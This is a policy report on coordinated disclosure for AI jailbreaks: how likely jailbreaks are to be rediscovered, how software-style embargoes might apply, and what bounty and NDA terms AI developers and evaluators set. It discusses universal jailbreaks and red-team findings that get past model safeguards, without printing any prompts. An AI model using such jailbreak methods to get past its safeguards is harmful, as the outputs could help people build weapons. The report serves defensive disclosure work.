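*HoF-Bench* (2026) supports the maintainers' account. It tested whether models weaker than the most advanced ones could find vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found in real software, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. Across multiple runs, the models found most of the vulnerabilities, though no single run did. Repeating the search improved results most consistently, and dividing the runs among different models helped further because the models missed different flaws. The test supplied the vulnerable files, whereas an attacker with a whole codebase would first have to work out where to look, so the real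 chance of rediscovery is lower.

The number of people able to run such searches is also growing. Lbath and colleagues found that systems built on openly downloadable models reached expert accuracy at finding flaws without human help in October 2026, about 14 months after the first system of any kind did. But only a restricted model had shown the same accuracy on code that experts had already examined for years, so there may still be few people who could rediscover a flaw in heavily reviewed code.

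Public records show the surge in discoveries but don't measure rediscovery directly. According to Lbath and colleagues, 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities were published in 2026 as in 2025, and reports of severe flaws at least ten years old rose even faster. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records name an AI system as the finder, so it is unclear from the records alone how much of the increase is due to AI. Repairs have not sped up. In one large programme, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, slightly longer than the three months assumed in the example above.

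AI has probably raised the rate of independent rediscovery for flaws that widely available tools can find, but there is less evidence of a rise for the flaws that are hardest to find. In the most striking recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

### Rediscovery of jailbreaks

There are no comparable figures for jailbreaks. The closest evidence comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Other people can therefore find a universal jailbreak for those two models without a leak.

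Two people who each find a universal jailbreak in the same model are not necessarily likely to find the same one, and a large number of jailbreaks can make a match less likely. Suppose a model has 100 universal jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and two teams each find ten at random. Any one of the first team's jailbreaks has a 10% chance of being found by the second team, but the chance that the teams share at least one is about 67%. In reality, some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, so both teams will tend to find the easy ones and will overlap more than in this example.

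The answer also depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. Two testers will rarely write an identical long prompt by hand, but they may well use the same general method. A classifier trained on one tester's prompt might then block the other's. UK AISI and Amazon's researchers each found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, so they rediscovered at least that it could be done. When deciding how long to keep a finding secret, it is usually most useful to compare methods, because a method outlasts any single prompt.

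People who use the same tools are more likely to find the same vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues counted two people who used the same testing program as independent finders, since criminals can use a public program too. A jailbreak that a popular red-teaming tool produces with its default settings is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long, even if few people have seen the log. If a vendor has trained its attack generator on one customer's findings and another customer uses it to find the same flaw, the second finding isn't independent, even though no one has leaked anything.

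News of a success can also increase ρ by prompting others to search. Herr and colleagues raise this problem for software, where other researchers take a run of published flaws in one product as a sign that it is worth examining.

Developers could use tests they already pay for to measure how often separate teams find the same flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, measures how hard a flaw is to find by its chance of being rediscovered. A developer that hires two red teams could have them work separately and then compare their results. If one team found 20 methods, the other found 30, and six were on both lists, the second team would have rediscovered 30% of the first team's findings. The same numbers give a rough estimate of the total number of methods, 20 × 30 / 6 = 100, though this is probably too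 low because both teams find the easy ones first.

Such a measurement would help a developer decide what secrecy can achieve. Ablon and Bogart observe that a low overlap can mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are a great many of them. For jailbreaks, the two cases call for different responses. If a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, an attacker who misses one will find another, so keeping a single prompt secret protects very little and the developer needs to block whole classes of attack. If a specialist team needs months to find even one, a leak could give an attacker something otherwise out of reach, so it is worth limiting access to the jailbreak to very few people.

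## Embargoes in software security and their use for AI models

Fixing a flaw quickly limits the damage from both leaks and rediscovery, but developers need time to make the fix. In software security, they get that time through an embargo, an agreed period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it from the public. Embargoes are part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or a deadline.

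### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the software's maintainers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires such a report to include the affected versions, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs and a reproducer, meaning steps or code that trigger it. The maintainers use the reproducer to confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They release the fix with an advisory, a public notice of which versions are affected and how to update. The finder or the vendor then publishes the technical details, sometimes a while after the advisory and sometimes with a working exploit.

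The practice grew out of a dispute over secrecy. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988, passed reports of flaws to vendors but published nothing until a fix existed, which some vendors took a very long time to produce. In 1993, frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing full details of flaws. Supporters of full disclosure argued that vendors repaired flaws only under public pressure, while vendors complained that publication helped attackers. Deadlines became the compromise, and in 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had fixed them.

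Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team may wait another 30 days before publishing technical details so that users can install the update, according to *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021). In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also reveals, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists the vendor, product, date and deadline, but no technical details. In early November 2026, for example, it listed a deadline of January 28, 2027 for Apple to fix flaws in its macOS and image software.

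The shortest of these deadlines applies to two private mailing lists that give the makers of Linux and similar operating systems advance notice of flaws. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. Members may use the information almost solely to fix the flaw for their users. They may share it only with colleagues who need it to do so and accept the same terms, and they may not ship an unexplained fix to customers early. A member who causes a leak must report it at once, investigate it and explain how to prevent another. A logging service used in an AI evaluation has accepted no such duties if it treats a red-team test like any other customer's traffic.

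The kernel's own security team releases a fix as soon as it can, but will hold it for up to seven days, or up to 14 in exceptional cases, if others need time to prepare.

| Who sets the rule | Usual maximum | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First report |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 30 for technical details | Report to the vendor |
| Openwall's lists | 14 days | First message to the list |
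| Linux kernel security team | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | When a fix is ready for release |

When an embargo starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If a reporter writes to the kernel team and to Openwall's lists on the same day, the lists' 14-day embargo may end before a fix exists. The kernel team therefore asks reporters not to contact the lists until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

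Some organisations set no deadline. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, normally requires the vendor's consent for publication. OpenAI may publish without it in some cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. A vendor that keeps responding could delay publication for much longer than under Project Zero's policy, although OpenAI may also publish if the vendor hasn't acted diligently.

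### Meltdown and Spectre

An embargo is harder to manage when many vendors must take part. The best-known example is the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two processor design flaws that let a program read data belonging to other programs or to the operating system. Spectre affected nearly every modern processor, so chip makers, cloud companies, and the developers of operating systems and browsers all had to make repairs.

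Jann Horn of Project Zero began reporting the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and other teams found them independently in the following months. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers joined the embargo. The companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018, more than seven months after the first report, and Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline to allow this.

Many others with affected machines knew nothing until the news broke. They included smaller cloud companies, the developers of the operating system OpenBSD, and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Intel told Congress in February 2018 that it had not informed US-CERT earlier because it had seen no sign of attacks. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Intel warned some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel chose to tell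 those who could help with the repair or who bought many chips, and nobody was responsible for representing everyone else.

Even the companies inside the embargo could not always work together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, complained later in 2018 that Intel had told Linux distributors separately and kept them from talking to each other. Distributors can discuss embargoed flaws on Openwall's lists, but the 14-day limit ruled the lists out for most of the seven months. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, concedes that 14 days may be too short for processor flaws, which also affect commercial operating systems whose vendors are used to longer embargoes. People have rarely brought such flaws to the lists, and never more than 14 days before publication.

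The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders could watch them rush through a large change that slowed computers and that nobody fully explained. In late December, an AMD engineer gave a strong hint by writing in a public message that AMD's chips were not vulnerable to a particular kind of attack. The Register, a technology site, published a story on January 2, and the companies released the details the next day, before all the fixes were ready. Later that month, Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

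Something similar happened on a smaller scale in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim had reported a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag under an embargo until May 12. On May 7, a developer known as Trevor published a closely related flaw after spotting it in a public code change, and Kim released the details of Dirty Frag before all the patches were ready. Trevor had not known about the embargo and told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

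The developer of a hosted AI model can avoid this problem by changing its filters privately, but coordinating with other developers is still difficult. If a jailbreak works on five developers' models, either publication waits for the slowest developer to fix it, or that developer's users are still exposed when the others publish.

### Embargoed bugs in hosted AI models

In 2026, open-source maintainers argued over whether AI had made embargoes pointless. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, started the discussion in April on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) noted that maintainers were using hosted language models to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If the provider trains on those prompts, another user of the same service might later find the flaw more easily.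 He thought maintainers should avoid language models altogether when working on embargoed flaws.

That would be hard to enforce. Stanley's projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, and the large number of reports was already causing more accidental breaches. Stanley wrote in a follow-up the next day that many maintainers relied so heavily on AI that they resisted any ban on using it for this work.

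The risk of leaks through model training turned out to be a weak reason to give up on embargoes. Greg Dahlman (2026) replied in the same thread that training a large model takes far longer than the 14 days allowed on Openwall's lists, and that even 90 days is probably too short for training to be the main concern. Stanley's colleagues estimated the training delay at about six months. They also pointed to business contracts in which the provider promises not to train on a customer's prompts, though Stanley doubted that every provider would keep such a promise competently.

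A prompt can still expose the flaw while the embargo lasts, because the provider may store it and a classifier could well flag a description of an exploit for human review. Dahlman worried more about the tools built around the models. The coding assistant Cursor, for instance, could by default read files without asking, so a maintainer might share an embargoed report without pasting it into a prompt. Maintainers can reduce these risks by using a local model or a zero-retention account, and an assistant that can't open the folder where they keep reports.

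Rediscovery is a much stronger objection to embargoes. Clemens Lang's account of several groups finding the same flaw during its embargo persuaded some maintainers to treat every flaw found with AI as public. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued that keeping an embargo takes time, which can delay the patch, and that this time is wasted if an attacker has run a similar model and found the same flaw. Bachmeyer would therefore refuse embargoes for flaws found with public models. A company account called ROI AI took the opposite view, arguing that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

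Kernel developer Willy Tarreau (2026) no longer holds fixes back under embargo, because users remain exposed for as long as an embargo lasts. Instead, he removes unnecessary details from a fix's description, then merges and releases it. Yves-Alexis Perez objected, in a message that Santiago Ruano Rincón (2026) quotes, that this hides important security changes from the people who package and use the software. They may then put off an update that they would have installed at once if they had known it fixed a vulnerability.

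Dahlman wanted to distinguish flaws by how hard they were to find. Someone running a small model on a home computer can find some, while others might take Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Tarreau answered that a determined attacker can run a small model many times. The *HoF-Bench* results support this, at least for an attacker who already knows which files to search. Dahlman also doubted that publishing early would speed up repairs, since AI has reduced the cost of finding flaws much faster than the cost of fixing them.

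In May, Linus Torvalds proposed that the Linux kernel project treat any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public. Replying to him about the kernel's documentation, Tarreau (2026) called this "only 99.9% true" and wanted to allow for the rare reporter who had guided the tool with extensive, skilled work. But the team had recently received as many as three reports of the same flaw within two days, and most reporters wrongly believed that they had done something exceptional. Under the kernel's current documentation, anyone who uses AI to identify a bug should treat it as public, but should only mention that they have a reproducer, not publish it. Alan Coopersmith (2026) reported that the maintainers of several widely used DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses, seemed to agree with the kernel developers.

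The kernel rule matters to AI evaluators because a jailbroken model may find a new flaw in real software. If a red team finds a Linux flaw this way, it should report the flaw to the kernel's maintainers, who will treat it as public, and report the jailbreak privately to the model's developer. The maintainers don't need to know how the red team jailbroke the model.

### Whether an embargo makes sense for a jailbreak

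The argument for applying embargoes to jailbreaks has four premises:

1. The developer can fix the flaw.
2. The fix will be ready before the embargo ends.
3. The jailbreak will stay secret until then.
4. Publishing it afterwards will do more good than harm.

Developers of hosted models can often block a particular technique, as Anthropic did in June 2026, even if they can't remove the general weakness. A software vendor can name the release that contains a fix, but it is less clear when a model developer has finished. A filter might reduce a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 1%, and people could still disagree about whether that is low enough. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it. The finder and the developer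 therefore need to agree at the start on a success rate that counts as fixed and on who will measure it. Otherwise, the developer can claim too early that the problem is fixed or extend the embargo indefinitely.

Evidence on how long repairs take comes from individual cases. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 was ready 18 days after the US government acted on the Amazon report, which is longer than Openwall's lists allow but well within CERT/CC's 45 days. Cattell and colleagues recount that in 2023, researchers who had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data told OpenAI and waited the standard 90 days before publishing. This case shows that a software deadline can work for a model flaw, but not that OpenAI needed all 90 days.

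Most users of a hosted model don't need Project Zero's extra 30 days to install an update. The exceptions are companies that run a copy on their own servers or buy the model through a cloud company with its own safeguards. Willis describes the same delay in software, where a flaw in a component is fixed for users only after the manufacturer passes on the patch and users install it. Allowing for these cases, 45 to 60 days seems enough for a new filter, but may be too short if the developer has to retrain the model.

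Whether a jailbreak stays secret that long depends mainly on how easy it is to find. The table compares deadlines using the formula for S(t) from the discussion of leaks. It assumes that only the finder and the developer hold the jailbreak and that each leaks it at a rate of 0.5% a month. As before, the rates are illustrative.

| Length of embargo | Rediscovery at 1% a month | Rediscovery at 10% a month | Half of flaws rediscovered within a week |
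|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 45 days | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 60 days | 0.96 | 0.80 | Below 0.01 |
| 90 days | 0.94 | 0.72 | Below 0.01 |

The last column resembles the conditions the kernel developers describe, in which no normal embargo is worth the trouble. The first resembles the case of a universal jailbreak that took a specialist team months to find in a well-defended model, where even a 90-day embargo carries little risk. Dahlman's distinction between discoveries that take little effort and those that take a lot is therefore useful for jailbreaks too. A tester who found a jailbreak in an afternoon by combining public techniques should assume that others have it and press for a fix within days, while one who needed hundreds of hours can reasonably give the developer longer.

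Publication brings fewer benefits for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A software advisory prompts users to install an update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Publication can still help other developers check their models, let researchers study the weakness, and show customers which products are safer. It also pressures developers who would otherwise ignore reports, which was the original argument for full disclosure. The main harm is that attackers may adapt a published method to models that nobody has fixed.

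An evaluator can avoid much of this harm by releasing the parts of a finding at different times, as people in software security already do. Project Zero announces that a flaw exists long before it publishes the details, and the kernel team wants AI-found bugs reported publicly but the reproducers shared privately. Openwall lets a reporter hold back a working exploit after the embargo ends and suggests publishing it 1 to 30 days later, depending on how long others would need to write one. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be to announce its existence early, describe the method after the fix, and publish the prompt later or not at all.

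### Open-weight models

Embargoes are hardest to justify for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall or repair the copies people already have, and an attacker will keep the old version. An embargo that lasts until the fix is complete would therefore never end, and one with a deadline would end with most copies still vulnerable.

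Secrecy also protects less in this case. People who run a model on their own machines don't face a hosting company's filters or account bans, and they can retrain the model to refuse less. A jailbreak prompt therefore gives a skilled attacker little they couldn't get otherwise. It may help someone less skilled, or someone who uses the model through a hosting company.

The best reason for a short embargo is that it gives companies hosting an open-weight model time to put a classifier in front of it before the jailbreak prompt spreads. The other reason is that jailbreaks found on small open models can also work on leading commercial ones. The finder should therefore test the jailbreak on commercial models and, if it works, base the embargo on how long their developers need. If it works only on the open-weight model, a few weeks' notice to the main hosts is probably enough.

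The public has more reason to learn early that an open-weight model's safeguards fail, because businesses choosing a model can't rely on a later fix. Evaluators can disclose the failure without publishing dangerous outputs, which they should withhold permanently.

### How evaluators have adapted the practice

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues made an early attempt to redesign coordinated disclosure for AI. Their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, covers any flaw, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Flaws include bias and other problems that a security team would not normally call vulnerabilities.

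The developer first publishes a detailed model card, a document that sets out what the model is for and which weaknesses the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. A user who finds a flaw submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have given. The developer checks that the samples support the report and decides whether the behaviour violates the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer. Once the developer accepts a flaw, an automated system keeps the samples and retests them periodically in case the flaw returns in a later version of the model.

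The panel would help with jailbreaks because developers and researchers often disagree about whether one has happened. But it would also give another party access to the finding, and the automated checks require someone to store a working prompt for years. A larger problem is that developers write their own model cards. One sample statement in the proposal describes a language model "with no protections", for which prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model) are out of scope, and a developer could exclude jailbreaks in the same way. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a rule that brings widespread uses of a model into scope even if the developer never planned for them.

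Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that every provider run a dedicated flaw-reporting programme, accept anonymous reports and publish a disclosure policy. These steps would make private reporting possible but would not settle how long a report should stay private.

Official guidance for evaluators has left that decision open. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, published *Best Practice*, which gives advice on automated tests. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of inputs and outputs and document any jailbreak methods they used and how well they worked. It does not cover red-team testing and has no rule on whom to tell about a jailbreak. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from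 the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators share enough for others to replicate their work where feasible. An evaluator who followed both would have a record of working jailbreaks and a reason to share it, but neither document gives advice about embargoes.

Independent evaluators have started to write their own disclosure rules. Under requirement 5.4 of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. Two evaluators could presumably meet this requirement, as Transluce describes it, with very different deadlines.

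Transluce, a non-profit that studies and evaluates AI systems, wrote its policy to meet this requirement. The policy divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it for meaningful help, leading to concrete harm in the near term.
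- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce's disclosure policy covers only the "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses that are most severe, such as those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks that attackers could use for such purposes. Transluce generally reports these to the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of that notice, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If Transluce thinks a vulnerability may affect other companies' models, it may also tell those companies.

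Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about such flaws before publishing. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether keeping the flaw private would help or harm public safety. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, for example, early publication could help parents choose a safer product and would be of very little use to attackers.

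These considerations closely match the premises about the fix, its timing and the value of publication. The policy doesn't mention the chance that someone else will find the flaw first. A 60-day limit may therefore be too long for a jailbreak that others could find in an afternoon, although the policy doesn't prevent Transluce from publishing sooner.

Open-weight models don't fit neatly into the two categories. A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model could be very dangerous, but it has no complete fix and so arguably fails the third condition for a security vulnerability. Transluce would then have to decide case by case whether to warn the developer. An exception for hazardous information partly addresses this by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, "especially for open weight models". The developer may receive more detail than the public.

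Transluce may also withhold some of the exact attack strings from the developer, although it promises representative, reproducible examples. It can then test the fix with prompts the developer has never seen. Suppose Transluce has 50 working prompts and shares 30. If the fix blocks all 30 but only 5 of the other 20, the developer has probably learned to recognise the examples without fixing the underlying weakness. However, Transluce has to keep the withheld prompts secret, possibly for years, and the developer starts with less evidence.

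A developer can lose its right to notice before Transluce publishes a flaw if it has no reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers from legal action, or if it has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat outside testers fairly, but publishing without notice exposes users to a flaw the developer has had no chance to fix.

The exception for binding agreements could matter most. Developers often give evaluators special access, such as access to a model before its release, and may require an NDA in return. If an NDA prevents Transluce from following its policy, Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. The 60-day limit also covers only publicly available systems, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak found before release. Evaluators with privileged access are more likely to find the most serious jailbreaks,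 as OpenAI's internal red team did with Astra. For those findings, the deadline will depend on what the evaluator negotiated before the test.

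## Bug bounties, confidentiality agreements and legal protection for researchers

An evaluator such as Transluce can negotiate its contract before testing begins, but a researcher working alone usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which depend on the type of programme receiving the report.

### Reporting channels, bounties and private programmes

A reporting channel is an address or form through which anyone can tell a company about a flaw, but the reporter isn't paid. The company may ask the reporter to wait before publishing, or it may set no terms. In a bug bounty, the company pays for reports and sets rules on which flaws count and how to test for them. A private programme is open only to people the company invites or accepts, and they often have to sign an NDA first.

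Confidentiality rules vary across Anthropic's programmes. The company has closed its unpaid channel for reporting flaws in its computer systems and now sends those reports to its public bug bounty. Under the bounty's May 2026 rules, researchers may not tell anyone that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the rules set no deadline for its reply.

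That bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to send to a separate email address. It is unclear whether the secrecy rule covers jailbreaks sent there, because the rule belongs to a programme that doesn't accept them. Anthropic's private programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons has much stricter terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent.

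### How many AI companies accept jailbreak reports

The largest survey of these policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), covers 264 AI vendors. The researchers chose vendors from product lists published by the research firm Gartner, to exclude companies that merely advertise themselves as AI businesses. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. Two of them independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

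In the paper's 2026 USENIX Security version, 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

Of the 264 vendors, 11 have policies that mention jailbreaks. Three of these accepted jailbreak reports and eight excluded them. The paper's 27% acceptance rate is the share of those 11, and about 1% of all 264 vendors publicly accepted such reports. By contrast, nine of the ten policies that mention model extraction, the theft of a model's weights or design, accepted reports of it. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors care about extraction because it threatens their own intellectual property.

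Vendors gave several reasons for excluding various AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five objected that reports were not reproducible. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The argument about the user's own session makes sense for an ordinary software bounty, which protects customers from intruders, but it fails for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

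The survey probably misses some programmes that accept jailbreaks, since ten vendors ran private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see. It also ended in August 2025 and gives a small start-up the same weight as OpenAI. The leading developers' policies should therefore be reviewed separately.

### What the leading developers offer

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications on April 23, asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions about biological safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed on all five questions would earn $25,000. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to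 $50,000.

Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a report may be unable to publish the company's explanation. OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent. When OpenAI launched this bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and told interested researchers to apply to its private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026).

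Anthropic's private programme dates from August 2024. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a round in which participants tested classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. The company offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. When the round ended in May 2025, participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or forums, which an NDA could not keep confidential because they were already public.

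Anthropic chose much more open terms for cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported plans for a new programme at the start of July, as the US government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5. Anyone may submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

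Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the government had just forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. That is plausible, but the programmes' different subject matter may also explain part of it. Anthropic points to a long-held view in the security community that finding and responsibly publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That reasoning applies less well to instructions for a chemical weapon, because defenders can't release a patch against them.

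The other large developers pay nothing for ordinary jailbreaks. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were available elsewhere online. Its later AI bounty excludes all jailbreaks (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), and the company asks users to report them through in-product feedback instead (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Meta accepts reports about its language models if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded similar limits at both companies in July 2025.

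SpaceXAI also excludes jailbreaks from its paid bounty. Its instructions, published under its old name, xAI, with an expiry date of June 2026, direct jailbreak reports to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report on chemical weapons to that address and received only an automated reply.

| Route for a jailbreak | Who may use it | Payment | What the researcher must keep secret |
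|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round | Every jailbreak, even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Anyone | None | The finding, until the timing of publication is settled |
| Email to Anthropic | Anyone | None | Unclear |

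Researchers can also sell vulnerabilities to a third party such as 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety guardrails. That is a small fraction of what OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak in biology.

The terms for jailbreaks appear to have changed little since August 2026. OpenAI's page for the biology bounty had the same text in late October as in August, including the NDA requirement. It still named GPT-5.6 as the model in scope, although OpenAI had promised to tell participants about later changes. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company did raise its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws in its software, which more than quadrupled on average. An exceptional software flaw can now earn over three times as much as a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

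### Why a developer might require an NDA

A bounty for CBRN jailbreaks pays people to produce dangerous text. A winning entry in OpenAI's challenge contains a working prompt and the model's answers to five questions that its safeguards should block. Those answers could give real help with a weapon, and a promise to wait 90 days before publishing them would be too weak because the company can't recall them once someone has posted them online.

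The fix may also be incomplete, so a developer can honestly mark a report as resolved while a related attack still works. Publishing the resolved jailbreak would help attackers find the related one. This risk is the best argument for the phrase "even resolved ones" in Anthropic's clause.

An NDA also lets a developer show participants things it would not show the public. Anthropic gave its participants classifiers before release, when it could still change them easily. It also lets certain users, whom it vets for legitimacy and information security, use models without CBRN classifiers restricting the output. A company would be reckless to give bounty participants that kind of access without some control over what they did with the answers.

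### Objections to the agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could do serious harm, but they argue that the NDAs go much further than this risk requires. Unlike an ordinary embargo, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have no end date, and they leave it unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

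Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why researchers should accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" with no guarantee of payment. Taking part is voluntary, and a defender of the programmes could argue that $50,000 is a good reason to join. But under the April terms, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person who succeeded. A researcher who spent weeks finding a different universal jailbreak and finished a day later could have received a smaller award or nothing, and still been unable to write about it.

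The argument that participation is voluntary also depends on researchers having somewhere else to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose policies give an email address for reporting jailbreaks, though without clear terms. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI also shows that an email may achieve little. A researcher with a dangerous finding and no contacts at the company may reasonably feel that signing the NDA is the only serious option.

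Critics also worry that strict terms deter researchers. Some jailbreakers publish on X, and a user of the forum Hacker News wrote of OpenAI's biology bounty that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". If many skilled people decline for this reason, the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is counterproductive, because their jailbreaks either become public or never reach the developer. The evidence so far is a handful of comments, and nobody has counted the researchers who declined to apply.

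The strongest objection to confidentiality terms is that they can keep researchers silent after a flaw is fixed. Developers have good reason to withhold dangerous outputs, and to withhold the method while a fix is incomplete. Neither reason justifies hiding for years that a tester broke a particular model or that the developer took four months to respond. Developers publish some of this information, as OpenAI did in its system card for Astra, but they choose what to include. The need to protect an unreleased classifier also largely ends when the company releases it.

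The two sides are closer than the rhetoric suggests, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs. An NDA could set a separate term for each part of a finding, keeping the harmful outputs confidential indefinitely and the bare result confidential for a fixed period, such as Transluce's 60 days. The developer would lose control over embarrassing news but very little protection against misuse.

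### Who decides whether a jailbreak counts

In both private programmes, the developer judges the submissions and so determines the researcher's payment. A verified universal jailbreak also weakens the developer's claim that its safeguards are strong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity. They add that Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers, yet those developers still dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

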